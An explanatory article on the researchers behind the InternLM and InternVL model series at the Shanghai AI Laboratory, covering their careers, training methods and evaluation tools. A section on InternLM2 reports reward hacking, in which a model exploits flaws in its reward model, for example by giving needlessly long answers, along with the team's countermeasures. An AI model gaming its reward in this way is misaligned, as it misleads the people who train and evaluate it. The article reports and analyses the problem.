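# The people behind InternLM: Lin Dahua, Qiao Yu, Chen Kai, Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory team

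## How the team came together, 2020 to 2023

InternLM is a series of large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict and produce more of it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that some Chinese reports call Pujiang Laboratory, develops the series and built the first version with SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company. InternLM belongs to the Intern family of models, which also includes InternVL, a multimodal model that handles images and text, and Intern-S, for science. InternLM is best known as an open-weight series, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the model, whether or not the laboratory also publishes its data and training code.

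Four people are most closely associated with this work in the public record. Lin Dahua is the senior researcher named on the language models, and Qiao Yu on the vision models. Chen Kai built the evaluation and software tools and later ran the large-model group. Zhou Bowen has directed the laboratory since 2024. Lin, Qiao and Chen all joined under the founding director, Tang Xiao'ou, each from an organization where Tang already held a position.

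### A city laboratory with a national title

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to He's news report *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). The laboratory was part of the city's industrial policy from the start, since the ceremony also included the signing of investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, among them projects from Baidu and Huawei.

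The Shanghai municipal government also funds the laboratory, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes. Its authors think the laboratory may also receive national money, especially if it has the formal rank of a "national lab", but they found only unofficial sources for that rank. In a recruitment notice, Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute".

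"New-type" in that phrase refers to a category in Chinese science policy, the New R&D Institute, and MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory puts it in that category too. Conlé (2024), in *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, explains how these institutes work in the southern province that pioneered them. A local government typically founds one together with a university, a company or a research team. The institute is a separate legal entity and can register as a non-profit, a public institution or a firm. It has wide freedom in hiring, and in Guangdong even the public ones are outside the state staffing system and have no guaranteed state funding. Shanghai may do things differently, but loose employment rules would help explain why some members of the InternLM team held a post at the laboratory and another at a company or university at the same time, an arrangement that confuses outsiders.

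### From Hong Kong, by way of SenseTime

Tang was a computer-vision researcher with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). SenseTime (2020) gives the lab's founding date as 1997, while CUHK gives 2001. In 2014 Tang and other core members of the lab started SenseTime.

Tang, a CUHK professor who had founded a company out of a research group there, then became director of the new public laboratory in Shanghai. He kept his ties to CUHK and, according to the university, signed a cooperation agreement with it on the laboratory's behalf on 6 January 2021. That September the two institutions opened a joint body in Hong Kong, the CUHK Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. At the ceremony, Tang presented the institute as the laboratory's base in southern China, one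 of several it was setting up with universities in Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities (CUHK, 2021).

According to the biography on SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page, Lin Dahua earned a first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2004, a master's at CUHK in 2006 and a doctorate at MIT in 2012, then spent two years at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Lin joined CUHK as an assistant professor in August 2014 and is also a co-founder of SenseTime. Lin has directed the joint CUHK institute since April 2021, some months before its public opening, and has held a dual appointment as "leading scientist" at the Shanghai laboratory since November 2021. In 2023 Lin held that post alongside the professorship and the tie to SenseTime.

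Chen Kai is a generation younger. Chen completed a first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and a doctorate at MMLab in 2019, under Lin and Chen Change Loy, then became a director at SenseTime, leading computer-vision research teams. Chen's personal page gives no date for the move to the laboratory, but Chen was there by July 2021, when *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab* (Jin, 2021) quoted Chen as one of its scientists. The best evidence for Chen's position in 2023 is the title on the personal page, "Research Scientist & PI" (principal investigator, the head of a research group). The page's latest entry dates from February 2024.

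OpenMMLab, a collection of free code for computer vision, moved to the Shanghai laboratory, as its developers did. It includes a widely used toolkit for detecting objects in pictures, which Chen's page dates to September 2018. SenseTime (2020) described OpenMMLab as a creation of MMLab, which the company called its joint laboratory. SenseTime's chief executive announced a major upgrade to OpenMMLab on 10 July 2020, and the mayor unveiled the Shanghai laboratory the next day. A year later OpenMMLab was part of OpenXLab, the laboratory's own open-source platform, and Chen explained it to the press. The developers began releasing code to the public about five years before the language models appeared.

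Qiao Yu came from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tang is the connection here as well, having been an associate director there since January 2009. Qiao's title in 2023 is less certain than Lin's. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists Qiao as "Leading Scientist and Assistant Director" in 2024, and Qiao probably held the same title a year earlier. If so, Qiao had a management role in the laboratory, while Lin's and Chen's titles don't imply one.

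It is difficult to judge how separate the laboratory and SenseTime were in these years. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies two researchers with ties to both, He Conghui and Liu Yu, but does not try to measure the overlap. It raises the issue because the United States has sanctioned SenseTime over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. The laboratory and SenseTime certainly shared products. In November 2021 they and several universities released a general-purpose vision model called Intern, which gave the model family its name. A topic page on the laboratory by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *上海人工智能实验室*, names the university partners as Tsinghua, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong University; CUHK's own account omits Tsinghua. The laboratory and SenseTime also launched OpenGVLab, a platform for general vision models, which Yicai Global reported in English in *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime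 Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform*.

### The first InternLM, June 2023

The same partnership produced the language model about half a year after ChatGPT. The announcement, which Language Log's *InternLM* reproduced in June 2023, credits the laboratory and SenseTime "with equal contribution", in collaboration with CUHK, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but names no individuals.

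The model had 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Training took around 10^24 arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill about 208 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor then held. The team therefore wrote its own training system, Uniscale-LLM, to spread the work over many processors. According to The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models*, the system could reliably train models of more than 200 billion parameters on 2,048 processors.

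Most of the text came from the web, and the team added encyclopedias, books, scientific papers and code. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. For this stage, the team used selected example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the language model towards answers the second model scores highly.

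To show what the result could do, the developers relied on four benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, all built from human exams:

- MMLU draws on American exams in subjects from physics to law.
- AGIEval has 19 sets of tasks from Chinese and American exams, nine of them from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam.
- C-Eval has nearly 14,000 questions in 52 subjects, in Chinese.
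- GAOKAO-Bench consists entirely of gaokao questions.

The abstract claimed "superior performance compared to ChatGPT" on these tests. The Decoder read the same results more cautiously and put InternLM level with ChatGPT on the exams, clearly ahead of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude on Chinese-language tasks, and behind GPT-4, including on C-Eval. InternLM also beat the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, then a popular open model. Three of the four tests contain Chinese exams, which gave an advantage to a model from a Chinese team with plenty of Chinese text. Two of the tests also share the gaokao as a source, so the four results are not fully independent.

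The researchers blamed the gap between InternLM and GPT-4 on InternLM's short context window, which meant it could consider only about 2,000 tokens of text at once. That can explain trouble with long reading passages, but it explains less well why InternLM also trailed OpenAI's best models at recalling knowledge, where questions tend to be short.

The comparison was with the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of mid-2023, so it doesn't show how the Intern models rank in December 2026. The context window was also soon surpassed. Later InternLM models have a window of a million tokens, according to the *Faculty & Researchers* page of OpenDataLab, the laboratory's data group.

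In June 2023 the team published a technical report on the first InternLM, the 104-billion-parameter model that made the headlines. It did not release the weights, but promised on the code-sharing site GitHub to share more later. It then released a 7-billion-parameter model in July and a 20-billion-parameter one in September. Outside developers could use these smaller models, which made InternLM's name among programmers. A 7-billion-parameter model runs on a single good graphics card, whereas a 104-billion-parameter one needs a rack of expensive hardware.

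### Who did what, seen from outside

The announcement credits five institutions but no people, so it doesn't show who led the work. Lin belonged to three of the five, and the phrase "equal contribution" doesn't indicate whether Lin's work counted for the laboratory, SenseTime or CUHK.

Author lists, when they exist, are more helpful. On a short machine-learning paper, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the group. This convention is harder to apply to reports on large models, which can have a hundred names, sometimes in alphabetical order, sometimes behind a team name. Readers then look for the corresponding author, the person marked as responsible for the paper, who is often a senior researcher. But that can be the person who designed the model, the head of the group that funded it, or several people, and papers rarely explain the choice.

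Personal pages are more specific, but people write their own. Chen's is better than most because it limits its claim. It lists InternLM among "projects led by me", followed in brackets by "finetune&alignment, evaluation, inference, toolchain". The list omits pretraining, the initial training on the 1.6 trillion tokens, and someone trying to inflate their role would probably have included it. OpenDataLab's page also lists InternLM among its projects. Both entries can be true, since a model needs data as well as tools, so a project's appearance on a page is better evidence that someone took part than that they were in charge. Company biographies have a different weakness. SenseTime's gives the month Lin's appointment in Shanghai began, but the company wrote it for investors and had little reason to describe what Lin did there.

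Press reports are the least reliable sources on rank and credit. In July 2020 People's Daily Online's *聚焦传承与发展 “前浪”“后浪”云端论剑全球人工智能未来* (2020) introduced Lin as an associate professor at CUHK, a month before his promotion by SenseTime's dates. China Daily's *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom* (2023) makes a more serious error in covering Intern 2.5, the successor to the 2021 vision model. The text names five developers, including the laboratory, but the headline mentions only SenseTime, and the article attributes the performance figures to SenseTime alone. Someone who read only the headline would take Intern for a company product. Such reports tend to credit whoever held the launch event.

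Tang's place in the team was clearer. He had founded the Hong Kong group and SenseTime, directed the laboratory, and held a senior post at the institute Qiao came from. He died of an illness in December 2023. Leiphone's headline described him as a leader of Chinese computer vision and the founder of SenseTime, but did not mention the laboratory, which he had also founded. Zhou Bowen, who had built his career at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, became the laboratory's director in mid-2024.

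## Qiao Yu and the vision models, 2022 to 2026

Qiao Yu was an assistant director of the laboratory by 17 November 2021, when SenseTime (2021) used that title for Qiao in announcing the general vision model Intern. Qiao still had the title in 2024, and so very probably held it throughout the years when the vision models were developed.

### OpenGVLab and the idea of general vision

At that time developers usually trained a separate vision model for each task: identifying what was in a picture (classification), drawing boxes around objects (detection), assigning every pixel to an object (segmentation) and estimating distances (depth estimation). "General vision" meant a single model that could do all four and needed little new data for each new use. According to SenseTime, Intern's average error rate was lower than that of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, by 40.2% in classification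 and 47.3% in detection, but by only 9.4% in depth estimation.

OpenGVLab, where GV stands for general vision, opened on 25 February 2022 to make this work freely available. According to SenseTime (2022), the platform offered free pretrained models, labelled images for classification (with detection data to follow) and a scheme of 100,000 labels. It also had a benchmark that scored a model on all four tasks after training on a tenth of the usual data. OpenGVLab later became the name of a team as well, which now describes itself as a research group within the laboratory. Its releases include InternImage, InternVL and a series of video models.

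The computer-science bibliography dblp lists OpenGVLab as part of Qiao's affiliation in its entry *Yu Qiao 0001*. Neither launch announcement names a head of the group, so Qiao's role in it has to be inferred from the papers.

### InternImage

The first of these papers, *InternImage* (2022), is the one most clearly tied to Qiao, who is its last author and only corresponding author. Wang, Dai and colleagues set out to revive an older kind of vision network when most large vision models were transformers. A transformer cuts a picture into patches and compares each patch with all the others. This lets it relate distant parts of the picture, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches.

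The older method, convolution, slides a small window over the picture, typically three positions wide and three high. At each stop it multiplies the nine values under the window by nine learned weights and adds up the results. This takes little computation, but the window covers only close neighbours, and the weights stay the same whatever the picture shows.

Deformable convolution keeps the nine samples but lets them move. At each position, a small side network looks at the local features and predicts two things for every sample: an offset, meaning how far to shift it and in which direction, and a number for how much it should count. In simplified form, the output at position p₀ is

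y(p₀) = Σₖ w · mₖ · x(p₀ + pₖ + Δpₖ)

Here x is the input feature map, pₖ is one of the nine usual grid positions, Δpₖ is its offset, mₖ is how much the sample counts, and w is a set of learned weights. When every offset is zero, the samples form the usual square. Other offsets let them spread out along a long bus or draw together on a small face. The side network learns the offsets during ordinary training, without labels for them, because better sampling gives better answers.

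The team made deformable convolution, an existing technique, work in a network with more than a billion parameters. They shared one set of weights among the nine samples to save memory, and split the features into groups, each with its own offsets. They also forced the nine mₖ values to add up to one. In the earlier version, the sum could be anything from zero to nine, which made large training runs unstable.

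InternImage then set a record on COCO, a standard test of object detection in everyday photographs. It scored 65.4 out of 100 on a measure of how accurately a model identifies objects and draws boxes around them. SwinV2-G, a transformer with more parameters, scored 63.1. In classification, InternImage came close to the best transformers but did not pass them. China Daily reported that the 2023 model Intern 2.5 scored above 65.0 on COCO. That model probably used InternImage for its vision part.

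### The first InternVL

InternImage produces boxes and labels, not sentences. To build a model that could answer questions about a picture, the group had to connect a vision network to a language model, and it went back to a plain transformer for the vision network. Chen, Wu and colleagues presented the result in *InternVL*, a paper at a major computer-vision conference in 2024.

The team thought the vision encoders in existing multimodal models were too small for the language models they were attached to. Language models had reached hundreds of billions of parameters, while the encoders had about one billion, and a thin "glue" layer joined the two. The team therefore built InternViT-6B, a vision encoder with 5.9 billion parameters. They tried different depths and proportions on 100 million image-text pairs and found that, at a fixed size, the shape hardly affected accuracy, so they chose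 the most stable version. They replaced the glue layer with QLLaMA, an 8-billion-parameter component made from an existing multilingual language model plus a billion new parameters for taking in visual features.

Training had three stages:

1. **Matching.** The encoder learned to give an image and its own caption similar representations, and an image and someone else's caption different ones. The team used 4.98 billion image-text pairs from the web, after discarding about a sixth of the original collection. A language model processed the captions, so the encoder learned to produce features in a form that language models could use.
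2. **Captioning.** On 1.03 billion cleaner pairs, the model also had to judge whether a text fitted an image and to write captions itself.
3. **Conversation.** The team attached a separate language model, such as the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and trained the combination on about 4 million examples of questions, answers and instructions.

Chen and colleagues report the best results on 32 benchmarks, but they compared InternVL only with models trained on public data.

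Later versions kept the encoder but no longer followed much of the reasoning behind it. By version 1.5, also from 2024, a small connecting network had replaced QLLaMA. Seven of the nine InternVL3.5 models use an encoder with only 300 million parameters. The largest model pairs the big encoder with a language model more than 40 times its size.

### InternVL3.5 and its successor

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released in August 2025, in sizes from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Their language components come from outside the laboratory, with most built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and one on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Some of the training text came from InternLM.

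The main novelty was in post-training. Reinforcement learning for a model like this can be offline, using answers collected in advance, or online, using answers the model writes as it learns. Offline training takes much less compute but stops improving the model sooner. The team's recipe, Cascade RL, starts with offline training and then switches to online.

In the offline stage the model trains on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It learns which answer of a pair is better, whether an answer is good in itself, and how to write the good one. In the online stage it writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r. The training signal for an answer is its advantage over the rest of the group:

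A = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model writes four answers and only one is right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The team therefore chose questions the model had answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, and added other recent data, for about 70,000 questions in all.

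They compared the recipe with its two halves on the 8-billion-parameter model, using the average of seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| Offline only | about 300 | 56.3 |
| Online only, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online only, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| Offline, then online (Cascade RL) | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

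This is good evidence for the order of the stages, since a few hundred hours of offline training raised the final score more than 5,500 extra hours of online training did. It doesn't fully support the headline gain of 16.0 points over InternVL3. That figure also comes from the 8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 44.3 to 60.3, but 9.3 of the 16 points came before reinforcement learning. At 2 billion parameters, Cascade RL added 12.2 points, compared with 6.1 gained before it.

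Two further techniques save computation. The first, the Visual Resolution Router, sets the level of detail for each part of an image. The standard model represents each image tile with 256 tokens, and the router can reduce this to 64 where little would be lost. The team measured how much the model's answers changed when a tile was compressed, and trained the router to keep full detail where the change was large. The router halved the number of image tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 80.2 to 79.8.

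The second technique puts the vision encoder and the language model on separate processors, so the encoder can process the next image while the language model is still generating text. At a medium image size, this raised the 38-billion-parameter model's throughput from 2.71 to 5.06 requests a second, and adding the router raised it to 10.97. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues present this 4.05-fold speed-up as a gain over InternVL3, but they measured it by comparing InternVL3.5 with and without the two techniques. For small images, the same model ran only 1.5 times as fast.

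The largest InternVL3.5 model scored about the same as GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, on general image tasks (74.1 to 74.0) but lower on reasoning (67.1 to 74.3).

The latest release in the series appears to be InternVL-U, from March 2026. In *InternVL-U*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) added an image generator to a multimodal model, so that one 4-billion-parameter system can understand, create and edit pictures. They report that it beats the 14-billion-parameter BAGEL at generation and editing. InternVL-U is small and specialized, and no larger general-purpose successor to InternVL3.5 seems to have followed. The laboratory's biggest recent release belongs to the Intern-S science series, which reuses the InternVL vision encoder. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) dates that release to 4 February.

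### Whose project is InternVL?

People often describe InternVL as Qiao's project. The papers give a less simple answer:

| Model | Paper | Corresponding authors | Qiao's place in the author list |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternImage | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Qiao Yu | Last |
| InternVL | Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Dai Jifeng | Second to last |
| InternVL3.5 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Zhou Bowen, Chen Kai, Qiao Yu, Wang Wenhai, Luo Gen | Third to last |
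| InternVL-U | Tian and colleagues, 2026 | Chen Kai, Zhang Hongjie | Third to last |

Dai Jifeng, the only corresponding author of the first InternVL paper, gave a Tsinghua University address for correspondence and held a second affiliation at the laboratory. The corresponding author has usually led the work, so Dai has a better claim than Qiao to have led that model. Wang Wenhai is the strongest candidate for having led the technical work across several versions, as first author of InternImage, third author of the first InternVL and last author of InternVL3. The InternVL3.5 paper also names Wang and Luo Gen as "technical leaders", a more specific credit than corresponding author.

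Zhou Bowen has also been credited with leading this work. Tsinghua University's *Intern-VL Series* (2026), on Zhou's faculty site, attributes the models from Intern-VL to InternVL3, dated 2022 to 2025, to a team "led by Bowen Zhou". Most of that period came before Zhou became director, and Zhou is not an author of the first InternVL paper or in dblp's author list for InternVL3, from April 2025. The site uses the same "led by" wording for the science models, in Tsinghua University's *Intern-S Series* (2025). The phrase probably credits Zhou, as director, for the whole institution's work, and it is poor evidence about who ran InternVL before 2025.

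Qiao is the only person named on all five papers, counting InternVL3. InternVL-U doesn't list Dai, Wang or Zhou, and it gives Luo's affiliation as Xiamen University. Qiao appears to be the senior scientist who stayed with the vision work as its technical leaders changed. That continuity is a form of leadership, but it doesn't make InternVL one person's project.

### Open release, safety and Qiao's present post

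Qiao has made very few public statements. The only one that is certainly Qiao's comes from the Intern launch on 17 November 2021, where Qiao said the aim was to "use one model to complete multiple tasks" and to learn from less data. The same announcement promised an open platform, but Qiao's remarks did not mention open release or safety.

At the OpenGVLab launch three months later, an assistant director of the laboratory spoke about openness and expressed hope that the platform would "foster the development of the AI industry". SenseTime's text gives the speaker's title but not their name, and Open Source For You's *SenseTime Reveals Open Source Computer Vision Platform* (2022) calls the speaker unnamed. Qiao held that title and worked in that field, so the words may well be Qiao's, but the laboratory could have had more than one assistant director. Qiao does not seem to have discussed AI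 safety in any speech or interview.

Qiao's name does appear on safety research. For 2025 alone, dblp lists at least five such papers:

- *SPA-VL*, a dataset for training vision-language models to prefer safe answers
- *B-AVIBench*, a test of how such models cope with deliberately misleading inputs
- *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, on finding gaps in language models' safety training
- *REEF*, a way of fingerprinting a language model by its internal representations
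- a survey of watermarking for language models

The last two are relevant to open release, since a fingerprint may help show which open-weight model an altered copy came from. These papers are weak evidence of Qiao's own views, because Qiao is neither first nor last author on any of them, and Shao Jing is last author on three. They are also a small part of Qiao's record of more than 400 conference papers, a few of which may be by other people with the same name.

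Supervision is a somewhat stronger link. Yang Chao, who leads a large-model safety group at the laboratory, did postdoctoral research under Qiao on how to attack and defend such models.

In mid-2026, the third-party directory LabIndex listed Qiao as lead scientist at the laboratory in its entry *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*. The InternVL-U paper confirms his affiliation as of March 2026, but not his job title. The LabIndex entry doesn't mention the assistant directorship, so Qiao may have given it up since 2024, or the entry may be incomplete.

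## Lin Dahua and Chen Kai: language models and their evaluation, 2023 to 2026

The laboratory developed its language models alongside the vision models. On 17 January 2024, about seven months after the first InternLM, it released InternLM2 with SenseTime, CUHK and Fudan University. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists a hundred authors in roughly alphabetical order, except for the last three: Qiu Xipeng of Fudan, Qiao Yu and Lin Dahua. The final place suggests that Lin was the senior scientist on the project, but the report doesn't assign roles.

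### From InternLM2 to InternLM3

InternLM2 has versions with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, trained on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, English and code. For about 90% of the training steps, the team used passages of up to 4,000 tokens. It then mixed in passages of up to 32,000 tokens, and finished with 24 billion tokens chosen to improve reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The models could find a planted fact almost anywhere in a text of 200,000 tokens. The newspaper reporter 郜 (2024) describes a more practical test, in which InternLM2 picked out the main points from an uncorrected transcript of a three-hour meeting.

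The short final phase raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.0 to 70.8. Cai and colleagues checked whether the model had already been trained on the problems by measuring how well it predicted their wording. It predicted GSM8K's public training problems much better than the test problems, and the test problems about as well as new ones that GPT-4 had written in the same style. The model had therefore probably been trained on the training problems, which is common, but not on the test problems. Some of the gain may be specific to this kind of question.

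InternLM2.5 followed on 3 July 2024, with a context window of a million tokens. According to the release text, which 猴君 reposted in *书生·浦语2.5开源,推理能力再创新标杆*, the model doubled its predecessor's score on a set of competition mathematics problems and could gather material from more than a hundred web pages to answer a question. The 7-billion-parameter version came out first, and InternLM also offers a 20-billion-parameter version for download.

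InternLM3, released on 15 January 2025, is a single model with 8 billion parameters. It can answer quickly or use a "deep thinking" mode, in which it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. InternLM reports in its documentation that the model outperforms Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training on only 4 trillion tokens, and that training cost over 75% less than for models of similar size. Training cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so this would mean those models used about 16 trillion or more.

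The laboratory credited better data, and proposed a measure called Intelligence Quality per Token. The measure divides a model's average performance by the amount of training data, as AIWalker explains in *How InternLM 3.0 Achieves High Performance*. This favours small training sets, because scores rise more slowly as data grows. A model that scored 70 after training on 4 trillion tokens would get 17.5 points per trillion, while a better model that scored 80 after 16 trillion would get only 5.

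### Why give the models away?

*SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (Liu, 2024) reports that companies could use InternLM2 commercially for free but needed the laboratory's authorisation. When it released InternLM2.5, the laboratory promised to keep commercial use free.

At the InternLM2 launch, Lin told the press what the model could do and named the media, education, finance and traditional manufacturing as industries that could benefit. Lin also said that everyone had been trying to catch up with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023, and that their goals would differ more from then on. Lin doesn't seem to have explained the policy of open release at this launch or the two that followed.

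In the InternLM2.5 release text, the laboratory describes its principle as enabling innovation through sustained, high-quality open source. On the day it launched InternLM2, the laboratory also opened a competition for developers, companies and start-ups, under the guidance of two city commissions and a district government. According to 郜, the competition was meant to develop an AI "ecosystem" and bring large models into industry. Free models suit that purpose, which also fits the laboratory's origins in Shanghai's industrial policy.

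Qiao was more concerned with the technology's limits. Liu reports that Qiao thought more data and computing power could not solve the problems of "illusion, trust and controllability", but that scale would remain the main way to develop language models. This is the second statement in Qiao's short public record, and it touches on safety.

### One reward model, several standards

The InternLM2 report is also the best source on how the team made its models safe to talk to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers. But the qualities people want in an answer can conflict. A full reply to a question about poisons may be both helpful and dangerous. For Llama 2, Meta used separate reward models for different preferences, which makes training more expensive.

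Cai and colleagues used one reward model and varied the instruction it received:

1. They copied the language model after its supervised fine-tuning and replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The original could already follow instructions, so the copy could too.
2. They assembled up to 2.4 million pairs of answers in which one answer was marked as better. The pairs covered dialogue, code, mathematics, poetry and other fields.
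3. They put an instruction in front of each example to indicate which kind of preference applied, and trained the model to give the better answer a higher score.
4. During reinforcement learning, they added the instruction for the relevant field to each question and answer before scoring. The language model itself never saw it.

In step 3, suppose the better answer gets the score r₁ and the worse one r₂. The probability that the reward model assigns to the correct order is P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The training penalty is

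L = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))² · log P

If the model ranks a pair wrongly, P is below ½, the bracket equals 1 and the penalty is the ordinary −log P. If it ranks the pair correctly, the bracket reduces the penalty, to about 0.33 at P = 0.6 and only 0.004 at P = 0.9. The model therefore learns mainly from hard pairs. A second term keeps the scores between −5 and 5.

To test the instructions, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without them and measured how often it picked the better answer:

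| Type of answer | Without instructions (%) | With instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, first set | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Helpful dialogue, second set | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Replies on Reddit | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Mathematics | 72.1 | 77.2 |

The instructions helped everywhere, but least on harmlessness, the preference that motivated the method. UltraRM, another team's reward model, chose the harmless answer only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model trained to reward helpfulness would do this, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is real. But the InternLM2 reward model reached 72.5% without any instructions, so most of its advantage over UltraRM must come from something other than the instructions, probably the training data.

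The method also leaves part of the conflict unresolved, because a person or program has to decide which instruction belongs with which question. A request for a dangerous recipe that looks like chemistry homework could get the wrong instruction.

### Repeated rounds against reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it tends to exploit its errors, a problem called reward hacking. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the language model will learn to give needlessly long ones. The team dealt with this by running three rounds of reinforcement learning and correcting the reward model along the way.

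The repairs took two forms. In the "fast path", the team looked for a hacking pattern after each round and compared answers from early and late in that round. It then built 20 to 100 pairs in which the answer with the pattern was the worse one. Cai and colleagues report that this was enough to largely stop the pattern. In the "slow path", professional annotators compared answers from several stages of training to improve the reward model more generally. The annotators could not keep up with training, so each round used only the labels that were ready when it began.

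The fast path works only if somebody notices the pattern, so it can't stop hacking that looks like good work. The team tested the instructions separately, but not the repeated rounds.

Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's win rate from 8.0% to 21.8% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. But it lowered the model's score from 48.7 to 42.2 on IFEval, where simple rules check whether an answer obeys requirements such as using only capital letters. In the text, Cai and colleagues praise the model's IFEval results but quote the scores from before reinforcement learning. A better score from an AI judge and a worse one from a mechanical check are consistent with some remaining reward hacking, but don't prove it. The evaluation didn't test how often the finished models refuse harmful requests, so it's hard to know how much safer the training made them.

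To its credit, the team released the models from before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can run that safety test themselves.

### Chen Kai and OpenCompass

Chen also claims leadership of OpenCompass, the laboratory's evaluation platform. Its second version came out in January 2024 with the Chinese name 司南, the word for an ancient type of compass.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCompass*, explain how the platform turns a model and a dataset into a score:

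1. **Set-up.** The user names the models and datasets, and chooses the wording of the prompts and the method of marking. The software pairs every model with every dataset, so three models and ten datasets make 30 combinations.
2. **Division.** A component called the Partitioner splits the work into small independent tasks. Another, the Runner, sends them to the available machines and can retry those that fail.
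3. **Answers.** A chat model writes a reply to each question. With a base model, which has had no post-training, the software usually compares how probable the model finds each possible answer.
4. **Marking.** The software extracts the answer from the reply, tidies it up and compares it with the reference answer.
5. **Summary.** It combines the marks into a score for each dataset, and related datasets into groups.

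Marking the answers is the hardest step. Rules take little compute and work well for multiple-choice letters, but they can reject a correct formula written in an unusual form. A second language model can judge such answers, but this takes more compute. OpenCompass can also combine the two methods by sending the judge only the answers that the rules reject. If the rules accept 700 of 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 50 of the other 300, the score is 75%. The judge can only raise the score, because it doesn't recheck the answers that the rules accept, even if some are wrong.

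The platform uses older work by the same people. It handles configuration with a library from OpenMMLab, the computer-vision collection that Chen led, and builds prompts with OpenICL, a toolkit whose paper has Qiao as last author.

Chen reportedly went on to head the laboratory's Large Model Center, a title that the early-2024 version of Chen's page does not list. Chen was still working with the laboratory in March 2026 as a corresponding author of InternVL-U, and also co-authored OpenCompass. Chen was therefore probably still there at the end of the year.

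The evidence for other team leaders is uneven. Duan Haodong is the named project lead of MMBench, the laboratory's test for multimodal models. Zhang Wenwei is an author of the InternLM2 report and, with Lin and Chen, of a benchmark that tests how well models use software tools. These credits are consistent with a role in post-training but don't show that Zhang led that work.

### Asking the same question four times

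*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a score can depend on how a test is run. The benchmark has 3,217 multiple-choice questions about images, covering 20 abilities. Lin and Chen are two of the paper's three corresponding authors, along with Liu Ziwei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

One MMBench question is how many apples are in a picture, with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right, so it gets the question four times, with each option moved along by one place every time. The correct answer is A, then D, then C, then B. The model gets the point only if all four replies are right. In the team's example, the model is right three times out of four, so it doesn't get the point.

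If the guesses are independent, the chance of passing falls from 25% to

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

Models' guesses aren't independent, and many models choose one letter more often than the others. The method handles this too, because a model that always answers A is right in only one of four rounds and so fails the question. The method is weaker when a question has fewer options, because there are fewer rounds. With two options, random guessing still passes a quarter of the time.

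The stricter rule lowered scores considerably. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images at the time, lost 10.8 points. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, gives 10–20% as the typical drop. The rule also widened the gap between two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 from 2.1 to 4.7 points, which suggests that guessing had hidden some of the difference.

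However, rotating the answer options can't detect memorised answers. A model that has memorised that the picture shows four apples will pick "4" wherever that option appears. More than 80% of the questions came from the internet, so some models may have been trained on the material.

### A developer with its own leaderboard

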